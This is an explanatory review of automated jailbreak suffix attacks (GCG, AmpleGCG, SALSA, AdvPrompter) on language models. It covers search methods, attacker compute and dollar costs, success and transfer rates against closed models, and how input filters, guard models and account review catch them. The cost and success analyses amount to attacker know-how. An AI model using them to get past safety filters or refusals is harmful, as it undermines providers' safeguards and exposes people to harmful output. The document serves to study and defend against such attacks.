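# Adversarial suffixes generated in bulk, and how well provider filters detect them

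## What an adversarial suffix is and where a provider can stop it

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. The first reliable suffixes, published in 2023, looked like random word fragments and punctuation, but some later ones read as ordinary prose. Attackers use programs to find suffixes, so they can produce them in large numbers. A suffix generator, which is a model trained on earlier successful suffixes, writes new ones without a fresh search. Providers, the companies that run language models as a service, respond with filters that inspect the model's input and output.

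### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. After its first training on web text, a model will continue nearly any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further on selected examples until the most probable reply to a harmful request is a refusal. This safety training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but does not guarantee a refusal, because changing the prompt changes the probabilities.

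A jailbreak exploits that. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out content the system would normally refuse to give. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then reworked by eleven known attacks. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the effect varied widely between models. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, perhaps because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

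Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the same idea as a transformation. The attacker turns a harmful prompt into a jailbreak prompt, and a judge then compares the model's answer with the *original* prompt. A suffix attack only adds tokens after the request and leaves its wording unchanged.

### How a search finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the search method on which much of the later work builds, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. Any search needs a score. A harmful answer can take many forms, so GCG scores only the opening, a few words in which the model agrees to do what the user asked. A model that has begun that way tends to carry on. Write *q* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *a*₁ … *a*ₕ for the tokens of the compliant opening. The score is then the loss

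L(s) = −Σ log p(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *s*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of the opening. If a suffix lifts the probability of that opening from one in a million to one in two, the loss falls from 13.8 to 0.7.

Finding a suffix is hard because text comes in discrete units. A suffix of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 30,000 allows 600,000 single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token at each position, to estimate roughly how much each swap would lower the loss. It then samples from the promising swaps, runs the model on each sampled swap to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

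To compute a gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through the model's internals, which requires the model's files. Users can reach a closed model only through the provider's servers, which return text, not gradients. An attacker who wants to use GCG suffixes against a closed model therefore has to find them on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when a suffix found on one model works on another.

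The sampling budget is the number of suffixes tried for each request, so a budget of ten on 100 requests means up to 1,000 prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt within that budget gets a harmful answer. If 30 requests out of 100 get one, the rate is 30%.

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and it worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. They also tested suffixes found on small open models against closed models, using 388 requests. On GPT-3.5, the best of three short suffixes worked on 47.4% of requests, the three joined into one long suffix worked on 79.6%, and trying all four raised the total to 86.6%. On GPT-4, the best short suffix worked on 34.5%, the long one on only 24.2%, and all four together on 46.9%. On Claude 2, the success rate never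 rose above 2.1%. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its running text gives slightly higher totals for the two GPT models.) Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have worked better on the GPT models because the open model Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled the GPT models more closely.

Those targets are three years old. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed one and measured a transfer success rate of 15%, though the paper names two different models as the source of the suffixes. Transfer evidently still works sometimes, but not reliably.

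An attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. Zou and colleagues asked whether the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) instead counted every answer that lacked certain stock refusal phrases, so a page of nonsense would count as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates and name the lack of a standard definition as one cause. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the choice of evaluator also changes how much protection a filter appears to add.

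### How suffixes differ from other jailbreaks

There is no agreed catalogue of jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types by how the attacker produces the prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also lists seven types, but groups them by mechanism, such as impersonation or persuasion. Three families are the most relevant for comparison with suffixes.

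Hand-written templates surround the request with prewritten text, such as a role for the model to play. They are very easy to reuse, and their wording repeats from one attack to the next, so a filter can match it.

In the second family, a separate attacker model rewrites the request. PAIR, a well-known example, checks the target's last reply to see whether the attempt failed, then generates a new version. It needs no access to the target's internals. Its prompts are fluent and varied, and may no longer contain the original request.

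In persuasion over several turns, an attacker starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the harmful one, so no single message has to look alarming. Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 such dialogues in Italian to study how intent emerges gradually.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a set of templates against the same models, using the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, with ten steps per request. The attack success rates were as follows.

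| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B (final version) | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

GCG comes last in every row of the table, but it ran for only ten steps, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used. The judge was also a small model, and Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to call safe answers unsafe. The results suggest that a new suffix search is a poor choice for an attacker with little time. A trained generator is much faster: *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write readable suffixes, produces them roughly 800 times faster than a search does.

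### One request through the layers

Suppose a user types a prohibited request, with a 20-token suffix attached, into an app built on a provider's model. The app's developer may already screen user input. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, recommends passing input to a small, cheap model before it reaches the main one. The small model runs its own safety classifiers, so the guide tells developers to treat a refusal to screen the input as a verdict of "harmful".

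**The input filter** comes next. It has the prompt to go on and no way of knowing whether the model would have refused anyway. One kind of filter measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)).

A 30-token request in which each token has a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Adding 20 random-looking tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 180. A filter with a limit of 100 would stop it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) explain in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that suffixes optimised to read fluently weaken this signal.

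The other kind is a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy. It might give a prompt a score of 0.93 for "breaks the policy" and block it because the score is above a threshold of 0.5. Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts it flags. A filter that flags 190 of 200 attack prompts and 60 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 6%.

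A filter's detection rate and false positive rate mean little without each other. Xin and colleagues tested six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, all without jailbreaks. LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, also from Meta, flagged every request in both sets, so its near-perfect detection of jailbreaks is not evidence that it can tell them apart from harmless requests.

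When Xin and colleagues added AdvPrompter suffixes aimed at the open model Vicuna-7B, LlamaGuard still flagged 93% of the prompts, barely fewer than without the suffixes. This is probably because the suffix leaves the request readable, so a classifier that judges meaning can still detect it. However, an attacker can also optimise a suffix against the guard model itself, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues include some of these suffixes in their tests.

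**The model's own refusal** is the layer the suffix was built to defeat. The model has more context than a filter that checks only the prompt, because it also processes the developer's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. Either the suffix shifts the model's output probabilities enough to produce a compliant opening, or the user gets a refusal.

**The output filter** receives the model's answer. This makes detection easier, because a harmful answer is in ordinary language even when the prompt that produced it is odd. In the AdvPrompter test on Vicuna-7B, the judge rated 49% of the answers harmful and LlamaGuard flagged 51% of them. A model that mostly refuses gives the filter few harmful answers to flag, so a low detection rate at this stage doesn't necessarily mean the filter is weak.

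Anthropic is one provider that describes these stages publicly. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), it says that it runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for a particular kind of harm. When one fires, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The strictest classifiers, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), read inputs and outputs in real time and block only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lets some customers it has vetted by hand use models without that block on their output.

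**Account review** takes place after the interactions and has the most material to work with. According to the same report, offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because no user is waiting, so the provider can use more computation. Reviewers can also connect events that look minor individually. Anthropic describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for patterns across an account, and comparing unusual spikes in activity with normal use. If someone sends hundreds of suffixes, the failed attempts also count as evidence at this layer. Penalties range from a warning to closing the account.

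Anthropic advises app developers to assign an ID to each user but lets them decide whether to pass those IDs on. Without the IDs, the provider can trace a run of suspicious prompts to the developer's account but has a harder time finding the person who sent them.

### Testing the model or testing the product

Most published success rates come from tests of the model alone, without the provider's filters. A test of the full product includes every filter a customer would meet. Xin and colleagues argue that an attack on the full product should count as a success only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful.

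Filters can make a large difference. AdvPrompter got harmful answers from Vicuna-7B for 49% of requests without filters. With LlamaGuard checking both prompts and responses, 6% of attempts got through unflagged. Some of those may have ended in a refusal, so the true success rate was at most 6%. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the practical threat. That is fair for attacks that take no account of filters, which include most of those they tried, though they did not test GCG. Their result is weak evidence about attackers who know the filter is there. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which attacks designed around a particular defence beat 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

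The boundary between the two kinds of test is also not always clear. A researcher who downloads an open model knows they are testing the model alone. One who calls a closed model through the provider's API may also be testing classifiers that the provider runs behind it, as Anthropic does with the small screening model described above. Unless the test log distinguishes the model's refusals from classifier blocks, the researcher cannot tell which layer stopped the prompt. Such tests rarely include account review, and the pipeline that Xin and colleagues define leaves it out.

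A product test can also require more of the attacker than one harmful answer. Anthropic's weapons report assumes that a malicious user would need dozens of answers over weeks, so a single lapse is not yet the failure the company fears most. In a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. The participants wrote their prompts by hand instead of generating suffixes with a program, but two suffixes with identical attack success rates could also differ in whether they produce one harmful answer or a dependable supply of them.

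## Working out what a batch of suffixes costs

Generating suffixes is only one stage of the work, although people who write about suffix generators often stress how few resources it takes. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports a generator that writes 200 suffixes for a harmful request in about four seconds. To build it, Liao and Sun first ran hundreds of slow searches and trained a model on the results. An attacker must still send the 200 suffixes to the target model and check the answers.

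### One-off cost and cost per suffix

Call the one-off cost *F*. It covers the searches that supply examples, the tests that show which examples work, and the training of the generator. Call the cost of writing one more suffix *g*. For a batch of *n* suffixes,

average cost per suffix = *F*/*n* + *g*.

Suppose the preparation takes 100 hours of computing and each new suffix takes 0.02 seconds (*g*). The average time per suffix, including preparation, is about 360 seconds in a batch of 1,000 and 0.38 seconds in a batch of a million. The average falls towards *g* as the batch grows, but never below it.

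An attacker who runs a fresh GCG search for every suffix has no such cost to spread. Each suffix costs a full search, *c*, no matter how many came before. The generator is cheaper overall once *F* + *ng* is less than *nc*, which means once

*n* > *F* / (*c* − *g*).

The unit can be seconds, money or arithmetic operations. The answer also depends on whether the user had to build the generator. Somebody who gets a finished one from its makers has an *F* of zero and saves resources from the first suffix.

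### What a fresh search costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a success rate at a fixed number of attempts doesn't show the attacker's effort, because one attempt can take far more computing than another. They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A TFLOP here is a trillion operations, not a speed. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* FLOPs to process or write *L* tokens. Working backwards through the model to get a gradient takes roughly twice as many.

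The cost of one step then depends on which models the attack runs. With a template, the target writes an answer and a judge model reads it. PAIR adds a pass through the attacker model that rewrites the request. GCG first has to score 128 candidate suffixes on the target and compute a gradient, so one step costs about

131 × 2*N*ₜ*L*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*L*ₐ + 2*N*ⱼ*L*ⱼ.

*N*ₜ and *N*ⱼ are the sizes of the target and the judge. *L*ₛ is the length of the request with its suffix, *L*ₐ is the length of the answer, and *L*ⱼ is the length of the judge's input. The 131 is the 128 candidates plus an allowance of three for the gradient.

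With a target and a judge of 8 billion parameters each, and lengths of 100, 250 and 2,000 tokens, which are in the middle of the paper's ranges, a GCG step takes about 246 TFLOPs, including 210 for the search itself. A template attempt takes 36 TFLOPs, including 32 for the judge. An attacker who read the answers instead of using a judge model would need only the remaining 4 TFLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on ten models from three families, with at most ten steps per request, and repeated each run ten times. Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the time half of the requests have produced a harmful answer. The table gives this in TFLOPs for the HarmBench requests and leaves out one model, which they used only to test transfer.

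| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B RLVR, the final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
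| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

In every row where a fresh search reached 50%, it used more compute than any other attack. On the final version of Tulu3-8B, it used seven times as much as PAIR and nearly 20 times as much as templates. The claim that suffixes take little compute is therefore wrong for an attacker who has to search for each one.

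The cost gap between GCG and templates widens as the target model gets larger. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the cost of GCG rises twentyfold and the cost of templates less than threefold. Part of that difference comes from counting the judge, which accounts for most of a template attempt's cost and stays the same size whatever the target. But GCG's success rate after ten steps also fell further as the model grew, from 99% to 73%, compared with 99% to 94% for the templates.

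More safety training did not always make the search harder. GCG never reached 50% on the ordinary Qwen3-4B but did on the version with extra safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the extra training used natural-language attacks, which don't resemble GCG's output.

The absolute totals are less reliable than the ratios. Even with the shortest lengths in the paper's ranges, the formula gives about 32 TFLOPs for a single template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model, more than the 25.7 reported for reaching 50%. By the same formula, a GCG step takes about 6.8 times as much compute as a template attempt, which is close to the measured ratio of 6.4 on Tulu3-8B before safety training.

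The ten-step limit matters more, because a full search costs far more than any figure in the table. According to the paper's hardware notes, ten steps of GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. At that pace, a 500-step search would take roughly 45 minutes to two and a half hours. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar range for earlier methods, from 20 minutes to several hours per suffix.

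Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test a suffix generator, so their ranking covers only attackers who start from nothing each time.

### How a generator spreads the cost

A GCG search tries many suffixes and returns only the best one. Liao and Sun found that many of the others also worked. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests with at least one working suffix had about 12,000 on average, so one search can supply thousands of examples. Liao and Sun ran searches on 445 requests, kept the 318 that had working suffixes for both of their test models, and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to generate a suffix for a given request.

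They then timed both methods on a single A100, a common data-centre GPU. Separate GCG searches for 100 new requests took 122 hours, or 73 minutes each. The generator wrote 200 suffixes for each of the same requests in 6 minutes altogether, or 0.018 seconds per suffix. Its total time rose roughly in proportion to the number of suffixes, from 3 minutes for 100 per request to 35 minutes for 1,000. So *g* stays close to 0.02 seconds across these batch sizes.

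Liao and Sun also ran one search over 25 requests at once, which took 6 hours and produced a single suffix meant for any request. This is a cheaper alternative to the generator because the suffix can be reused at no cost. But they point out that developers can easily block such a suffix once it leaks. The generator's advantage is the variety of its suffixes more than their price.

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) kept the same design but tried to reduce the number of attempts an attack needs by training on about 5 million examples instead of 58,000 and using a stricter judge to pick them. The version aimed at closed models also needed new searches on 192 requests, each run against four open models at once. Those four models have 40 billion parameters in total, so scoring each candidate takes nearly six times as much compute as it would on one 7-billion-parameter model.

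*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) aims to lower the other part of the formula, the cost of each further suffix. Its generator is a small two-layer network instead of a full language model. The generator ignores the request, so any suffix it writes can go with any request. This can work because some GCG suffixes succeed on many requests besides the one they came from, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. For training data, Rajput and Subramanyam reused 1,686 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had already found, instead of running their own searches.

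Their timings, with Llama-2-13b-chat as the target, are as follows.

| Method | Suffixes per request | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 366.85 |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 100 | 3.46 |
| SALSA | 100 | 0.041 |

SALSA took 0.008 seconds to generate one suffix and 0.041 seconds to generate 100. Each additional suffix therefore takes about 0.0003 seconds, and start-up accounts for nearly a fifth of the time for 100.

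The AmpleGCG-Plus figure is about twice what Liao and Sun measured for the original AmpleGCG at 100 suffixes, which is close enough given the different set-ups. The GCG figure is harder to explain, because six minutes is a twelfth of the time Liao and Sun needed, even though the target is nearly twice as large. Rajput and Subramanyam don't name their hardware, so faster GPUs may account for some of the gap. If their GCG time is too low, the table understates how much time a generator saves per request.

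All three generators learn from GCG output, which mostly looks random. AdvPrompter is a language model that writes readable suffixes instead. Paulus and colleagues trained it by alternating two steps: a search for suffixes that work and read naturally, and further training on what the search found. The search needs the target's output probabilities but no gradients. Once trained, AdvPrompter takes one to two seconds per suffix. Paulus and colleagues call this amortised optimisation, which the formula represents as *F*/*n*: the computation spent solving many problems during training means that each later problem of the same kind takes little.

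One to two seconds is much longer than the 0.035 seconds that AmpleGCG-Plus needs per suffix in Rajput and Subramanyam's table, though nobody measured the two on the same machine. Readable suffixes may also take more work to prepare. *GASP* (2024), which presents a competing generator, also says that learning to produce suffixes is more efficient than searching for each one, but it calls AdvPrompter's training search an inefficient way to find strong examples. When Kumar and colleagues tried AdvPrompter on Llama-2-7B-Chat, some of its suffixes still looked unnatural.

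### A batch for 1,000 requests

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 harmful requests. At the speeds Rajput and Subramanyam report,

- GCG takes 1,000 × 366.85 seconds, or about 102 hours;
- AmpleGCG-Plus takes 1,000 × 3.46 seconds, or about 58 minutes;
- SALSA takes 1,000 × 0.041 seconds, or 41 seconds.

GCG produces 1,000 suffixes in that time and each generator produces 100,000. SALSA could take even less than 41 seconds, because its suffixes don't depend on the request. The attacker could generate 100 of them once, in 0.041 seconds, and try the same 100 on every request. Generating new ones for each request only adds variety, which matters if the provider blocks strings it has already seen.

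These totals leave out the time spent on the original searches. Including it requires the number of searches behind each generator. AmpleGCG used 445, and AmpleGCG-Plus for Llama-2 built on the same data. For SALSA, Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 searches on one model and 50 on two others. It isn't clear whether that means 50 each, so the total is 350 or 400. This estimate uses 400 for SALSA and assumes that every search took 366.85 seconds. That is probably too long for SALSA, whose examples came from smaller models than the one timed.

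The searches then add 45 hours to AmpleGCG-Plus and 41 hours to SALSA. Counting *n* in requests, the break-even points are

- AmpleGCG-Plus: 445 × 366.85 / (366.85 − 3.46), or about 450 requests;
- SALSA: 400 × 366.85 / (366.85 − 0.041), or just over 400 requests.

Both break-even points are almost the same as the number of searches used to build the generator, because generating suffixes takes so little time that each new request saves nearly a whole search. The break-even point therefore hardly depends on how long a search takes. If each search took Liao and Sun's 73 minutes instead of 6, AmpleGCG would still break even at about 446 requests, although its searches would have taken 543 hours instead of 45.

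The average cost per request, in seconds and with the searches included, falls quickly after that point.

| Requests | GCG | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 367 | 1,636 | 1,467 |
| 1,000 | 367 | 167 | 147 |
| 10,000 | 367 | 20 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 367 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

For 100 requests, a generator built from scratch costs about four times as much as searching, but for 1,000 it costs less than half as much. SALSA is 85 times faster than AmpleGCG-Plus, but this barely lowers the total cost unless the batch is very large, because the searches make up most of the cost of both in smaller batches.

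An attacker who has somebody else's suffixes can also draw from those directly instead of using a generator. Rajput and Subramanyam tried this as a control. It worked less often than SALSA on the same closed model, but it worked on some requests and needed no training.

### What the timings leave out

The break-even points above cover only the searches. To find out which candidates worked, Liao and Sun also had to get an answer to each one and have it judged. A search produced about 192,000 candidates per request, so 445 requests mean roughly 85 million answers of up to 100 tokens. Scoring a candidate during the search takes one pass over about 100 tokens, so testing the candidates probably took at least as many FLOPs as finding them.

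Training seems to take less compute than the searches. None of the three generator papers gives a training time, but the FLOP rule gives an estimate for AmpleGCG-Plus. If each of its 5 million examples has 40 tokens and training goes through them three times, training takes about 25 million TFLOPs, compared with about 160 million for the 445 searches. Adding testing and training moves the break-even point for AmpleGCG-Plus from about 450 requests to roughly 950. Building a generator for one batch of 1,000 requests would then hardly be worthwhile, but it could still make sense for somebody who plans to use it for months.

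The cost of sending the suffixes to the target is a larger omission, because it recurs with every batch. Trying a hundred suffixes on each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 queries. The estimates here use assumed round prices of $2 an hour for a GPU and a tenth of a cent for each reply from the target.

| Method | Writing suffixes | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | $204 | $1 | $205 |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | $1.92 | $100 | $102 |
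| SALSA | $0.02 | $100 | $100 |

At these prices, SALSA's greater speed saves the attacker $1.90 out of $102. If the attacker also has to pay for the original searches, the totals rise to about $193 for AmpleGCG-Plus and $182 for SALSA, not far below the $205 for GCG.

An attacker can of course stop as soon as a suffix works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. With *q* for the price of a query and *v* for the price of checking the answer,

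cost per successful request = (*g* + *q* + *v*) / *p*,

leaving out the one-off cost. If one attempt in 20 works, a success takes 20 queries and the bill for replies in the example falls from $100 to $20. The formula also shows where an improvement would help an attacker most. With *g* already close to zero, making the generator faster saves almost nothing, while doubling *p* halves the whole bill. On cost grounds, Kumar and colleagues' aim of needing fewer attempts therefore matters more than Rajput and Subramanyam's speed-up. In practice attempts are not independent, since some requests resist nearly every suffix, and an attacker who keeps trying those will spend more than the formula suggests.

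The cost of queries limited the researchers' own tests. Liao and Sun, and later Kumar and colleagues, tested closed models on 50 requests instead of 100 to save money. Rajput and Subramanyam repeated their test five times on an open model but did not repeat it on closed ones, because each repeat would have required another 10,000 paid replies.

Queries also take time. If each reply takes five seconds and the attacker sends one query at a time, 100,000 replies take 139 hours, longer than the 102 hours of GCG searches that the generator was meant to save. Sending many queries at once shortens the wait, but only up to the provider's rate limits. Hundreds of attempts on the same request are also easier to notice than one.

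The attacker also has to check the answers. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 100,000 answers would need 833 hours, so a large batch requires an automatic judge. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' accounting, judging an answer takes about eight times as much computing as the target uses to write it. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues show cases where the judge that Liao and Sun used marked a useless answer as harmful. An attacker with such a judge would stop too early on some requests and have to go back to them.

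On these figures, a provider seems to have little to gain from making suffixes harder to write. Once a generator exists, its output costs almost nothing. The provider can't control the attacker's GPUs, but it does control the price and speed of queries, and it can lower *p* with better filters. In the example with one success in 20 attempts, a filter that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts would raise the number of queries per success from 20 to 200.

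### Comparison with people

It would help to know how much labor the same work takes by hand. Paulus and colleagues call manual red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) inefficient and time-consuming, and Rajput and Subramanyam say that hand-written jailbreaks take a great deal of ingenuity, but neither paper gives a figure. Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures don't settle the question either, because they count FLOPs and leave out the hours people spent writing templates. That is partly why templates have the lowest figure of any attack in their table.

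The formula for average cost also applies to templates written by people, since writing one is a one-off cost and reusing it is nearly free. At $50 an hour, the $204 for GCG searches in the example would pay a tester for about four hours of work. If the tester could write a template in that time that worked on most of the 1,000 requests, it would cost about the same as the searches. A generator built from scratch would cost nearly the same, at $182 to $193 for its searches, suffixes and replies, excluding testing and training. Unlike a template, which repeats the same wording in all 1,000 prompts, a generator can give every prompt a different suffix.

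## Measuring how many generated suffixes work

A suffix that costs almost nothing to generate is useless to an attacker if the target model still refuses, so the cost of a successful request depends on *p*, the chance that a single attempt works. Published tests give a fairly good estimate of *p* for one old open model and much rougher estimates for closed models.

### Success rate and sampling budget

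Rajput and Subramanyam measured how SALSA's attack success rate changes with *N*, the number of generated suffixes tried on each request. They tested it on Llama-2-13b-chat with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. None of the generator's training suffixes came from this model. They used an automatic judge to classify which answers violated policy.

With one suffix per request, the success rate was 5%. If every attempt had a 5% chance, independently of the others, all *N* attempts would fail with probability 0.95ᴺ, so

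attack success rate = 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

The table compares this formula with the measurements. The last column assumes instead that four in five requests have a 6% chance per attempt and one in five has a 1.5% chance.

| Suffixes per request | Measured | 5% for every request | 6% for most, 1.5% for some |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 52% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 79% |
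| 50 | 84% | 92% | 87% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 95% |

At 5% per attempt, the first success takes 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average. The simple formula stays within six percentage points of the measurements up to 35 suffixes, then overestimates the attacker's success. At 50 suffixes, it predicts that 8 of the 100 requests will go unanswered, but the measured number was 16.

The gap probably arises because some requests are harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. The last column allows for this and fits better, though other mixtures would fit too. With only 100 requests, chance could also explain part of the gap. Five repeats at a budget of 100 averaged 98.6%, which is higher than the 96% in the table and close to the simple formula's prediction. Rajput and Subramanyam report no repeats at 50, where the formula is furthest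 off.

Kumar and colleagues provide clearer evidence that some requests are harder than others. They tried 100 AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes per request on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and an average of about seven different suffixes worked per request. According to one judge, no suffix worked on 4 of the 100 requests. That number rose to 10 when two judges had to agree that a suffix had worked. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success on every request, practically every request would have had at least one success in 100 attempts.

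Their counts also help check the 20-attempt estimate. With 100 suffixes per request, seven succeeded, or about one in 14. With 200 the rate was one in 19, and with 400 it was one in 26. The rate may fall partly because these counts leave out repeated suffixes.

The estimate needs this support because the 5% figure comes from only five successes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, or 9 to 46 attempts per success. The full SALSA curve gives a more stable estimate. Linear interpolation between its measured points implies that an attacker who stops at the first success or after 100 attempts would make about 25 attempts per request, or 26 per success. A success takes about 21 attempts within the first 25 attempts on each request, and about 42 after that. An attacker who doesn't care which requests succeed would therefore need fewer attempts per success by giving up early on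 the difficult ones.

Individually, the generated suffixes are weaker than those found by a search. A GCG search on Llama-2-13b-chat itself gave a success rate of 22% in the same tests. By the formula, SALSA would need about five suffixes to match that rate.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

An average success rate of 5% could come from many weak suffixes or a few strong ones. Rajput and Subramanyam drew new suffixes for every request, so a generator whose suffixes each work on 5% of requests could give them the same curve as one where a tenth of the suffixes work on half of all requests and the rest never work. They interpret the curve's steep rise as a sign that success is spread over many weak suffixes, but it could also come from a few strong ones. The difference matters because a provider could remove most of the threat from the second generator by recognising its strong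 suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested suffixes one by one and found that some work on far more requests than others. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each time against a single harmful request. They then tried the resulting suffixes on 741 requests, which made nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Researchers call this ability to work across requests universality, and it also depends on the model. In a smaller test, the average GCG suffix worked on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% to Gemma2-2B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B.

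The explanation involves a few fixed tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the model's answer. At those tokens, the model combines information from the earlier text just before it replies. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, and nearly all of them failed. In a second experiment, they copied the model's internal activity at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then worked.

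They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at those positions. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including hand-written jailbreak instructions, while the harmful request's contribution shrank. If the request contributes little compared with the suffix, its content matters less, so the same suffix can work on many requests.

Across 350 suffixes, this measure had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with universality. The most universal suffixes consistently scored high, but the mechanism doesn't fully predict which suffixes will be strong. The study covers GCG suffixes on small models, and readable suffixes may work differently.

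### Transfer to other models

Success on closed models depends on transfer. Rajput and Subramanyam tried 100 suffixes on each of 100 requests against two OpenAI models. The last column of the table gives the minimum and maximum number of attempts per success for an attacker who moves to the next request once a suffix works. With 45 successes, for example, the 55 failed requests use 5,500 attempts, and each successful request takes between 1 and 100 more.

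| Target | Source of suffixes | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AmpleGCG-Plus | 98% | 3 to 102 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | SALSA | 99% | 2 to 101 |
| GPT-4o | AmpleGCG-Plus | 1% | 9,901 to 10,000 |
| GPT-4o | AmpleGCG-Plus, trained on suffixes from more models | 22% | 356 to 455 |
| GPT-4o | SALSA's training suffixes, used directly | 32% | 214 to 313 |
| GPT-4o | SALSA | 45% | 123 to 222 |

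A success with SALSA takes at least 123 attempts on GPT-4o, compared with about 26 on Llama-2-13b-chat. At the assumed price of a tenth of a cent per reply, a success on GPT-4o still costs only 12 to 22 cents, which would hardly deter anyone.

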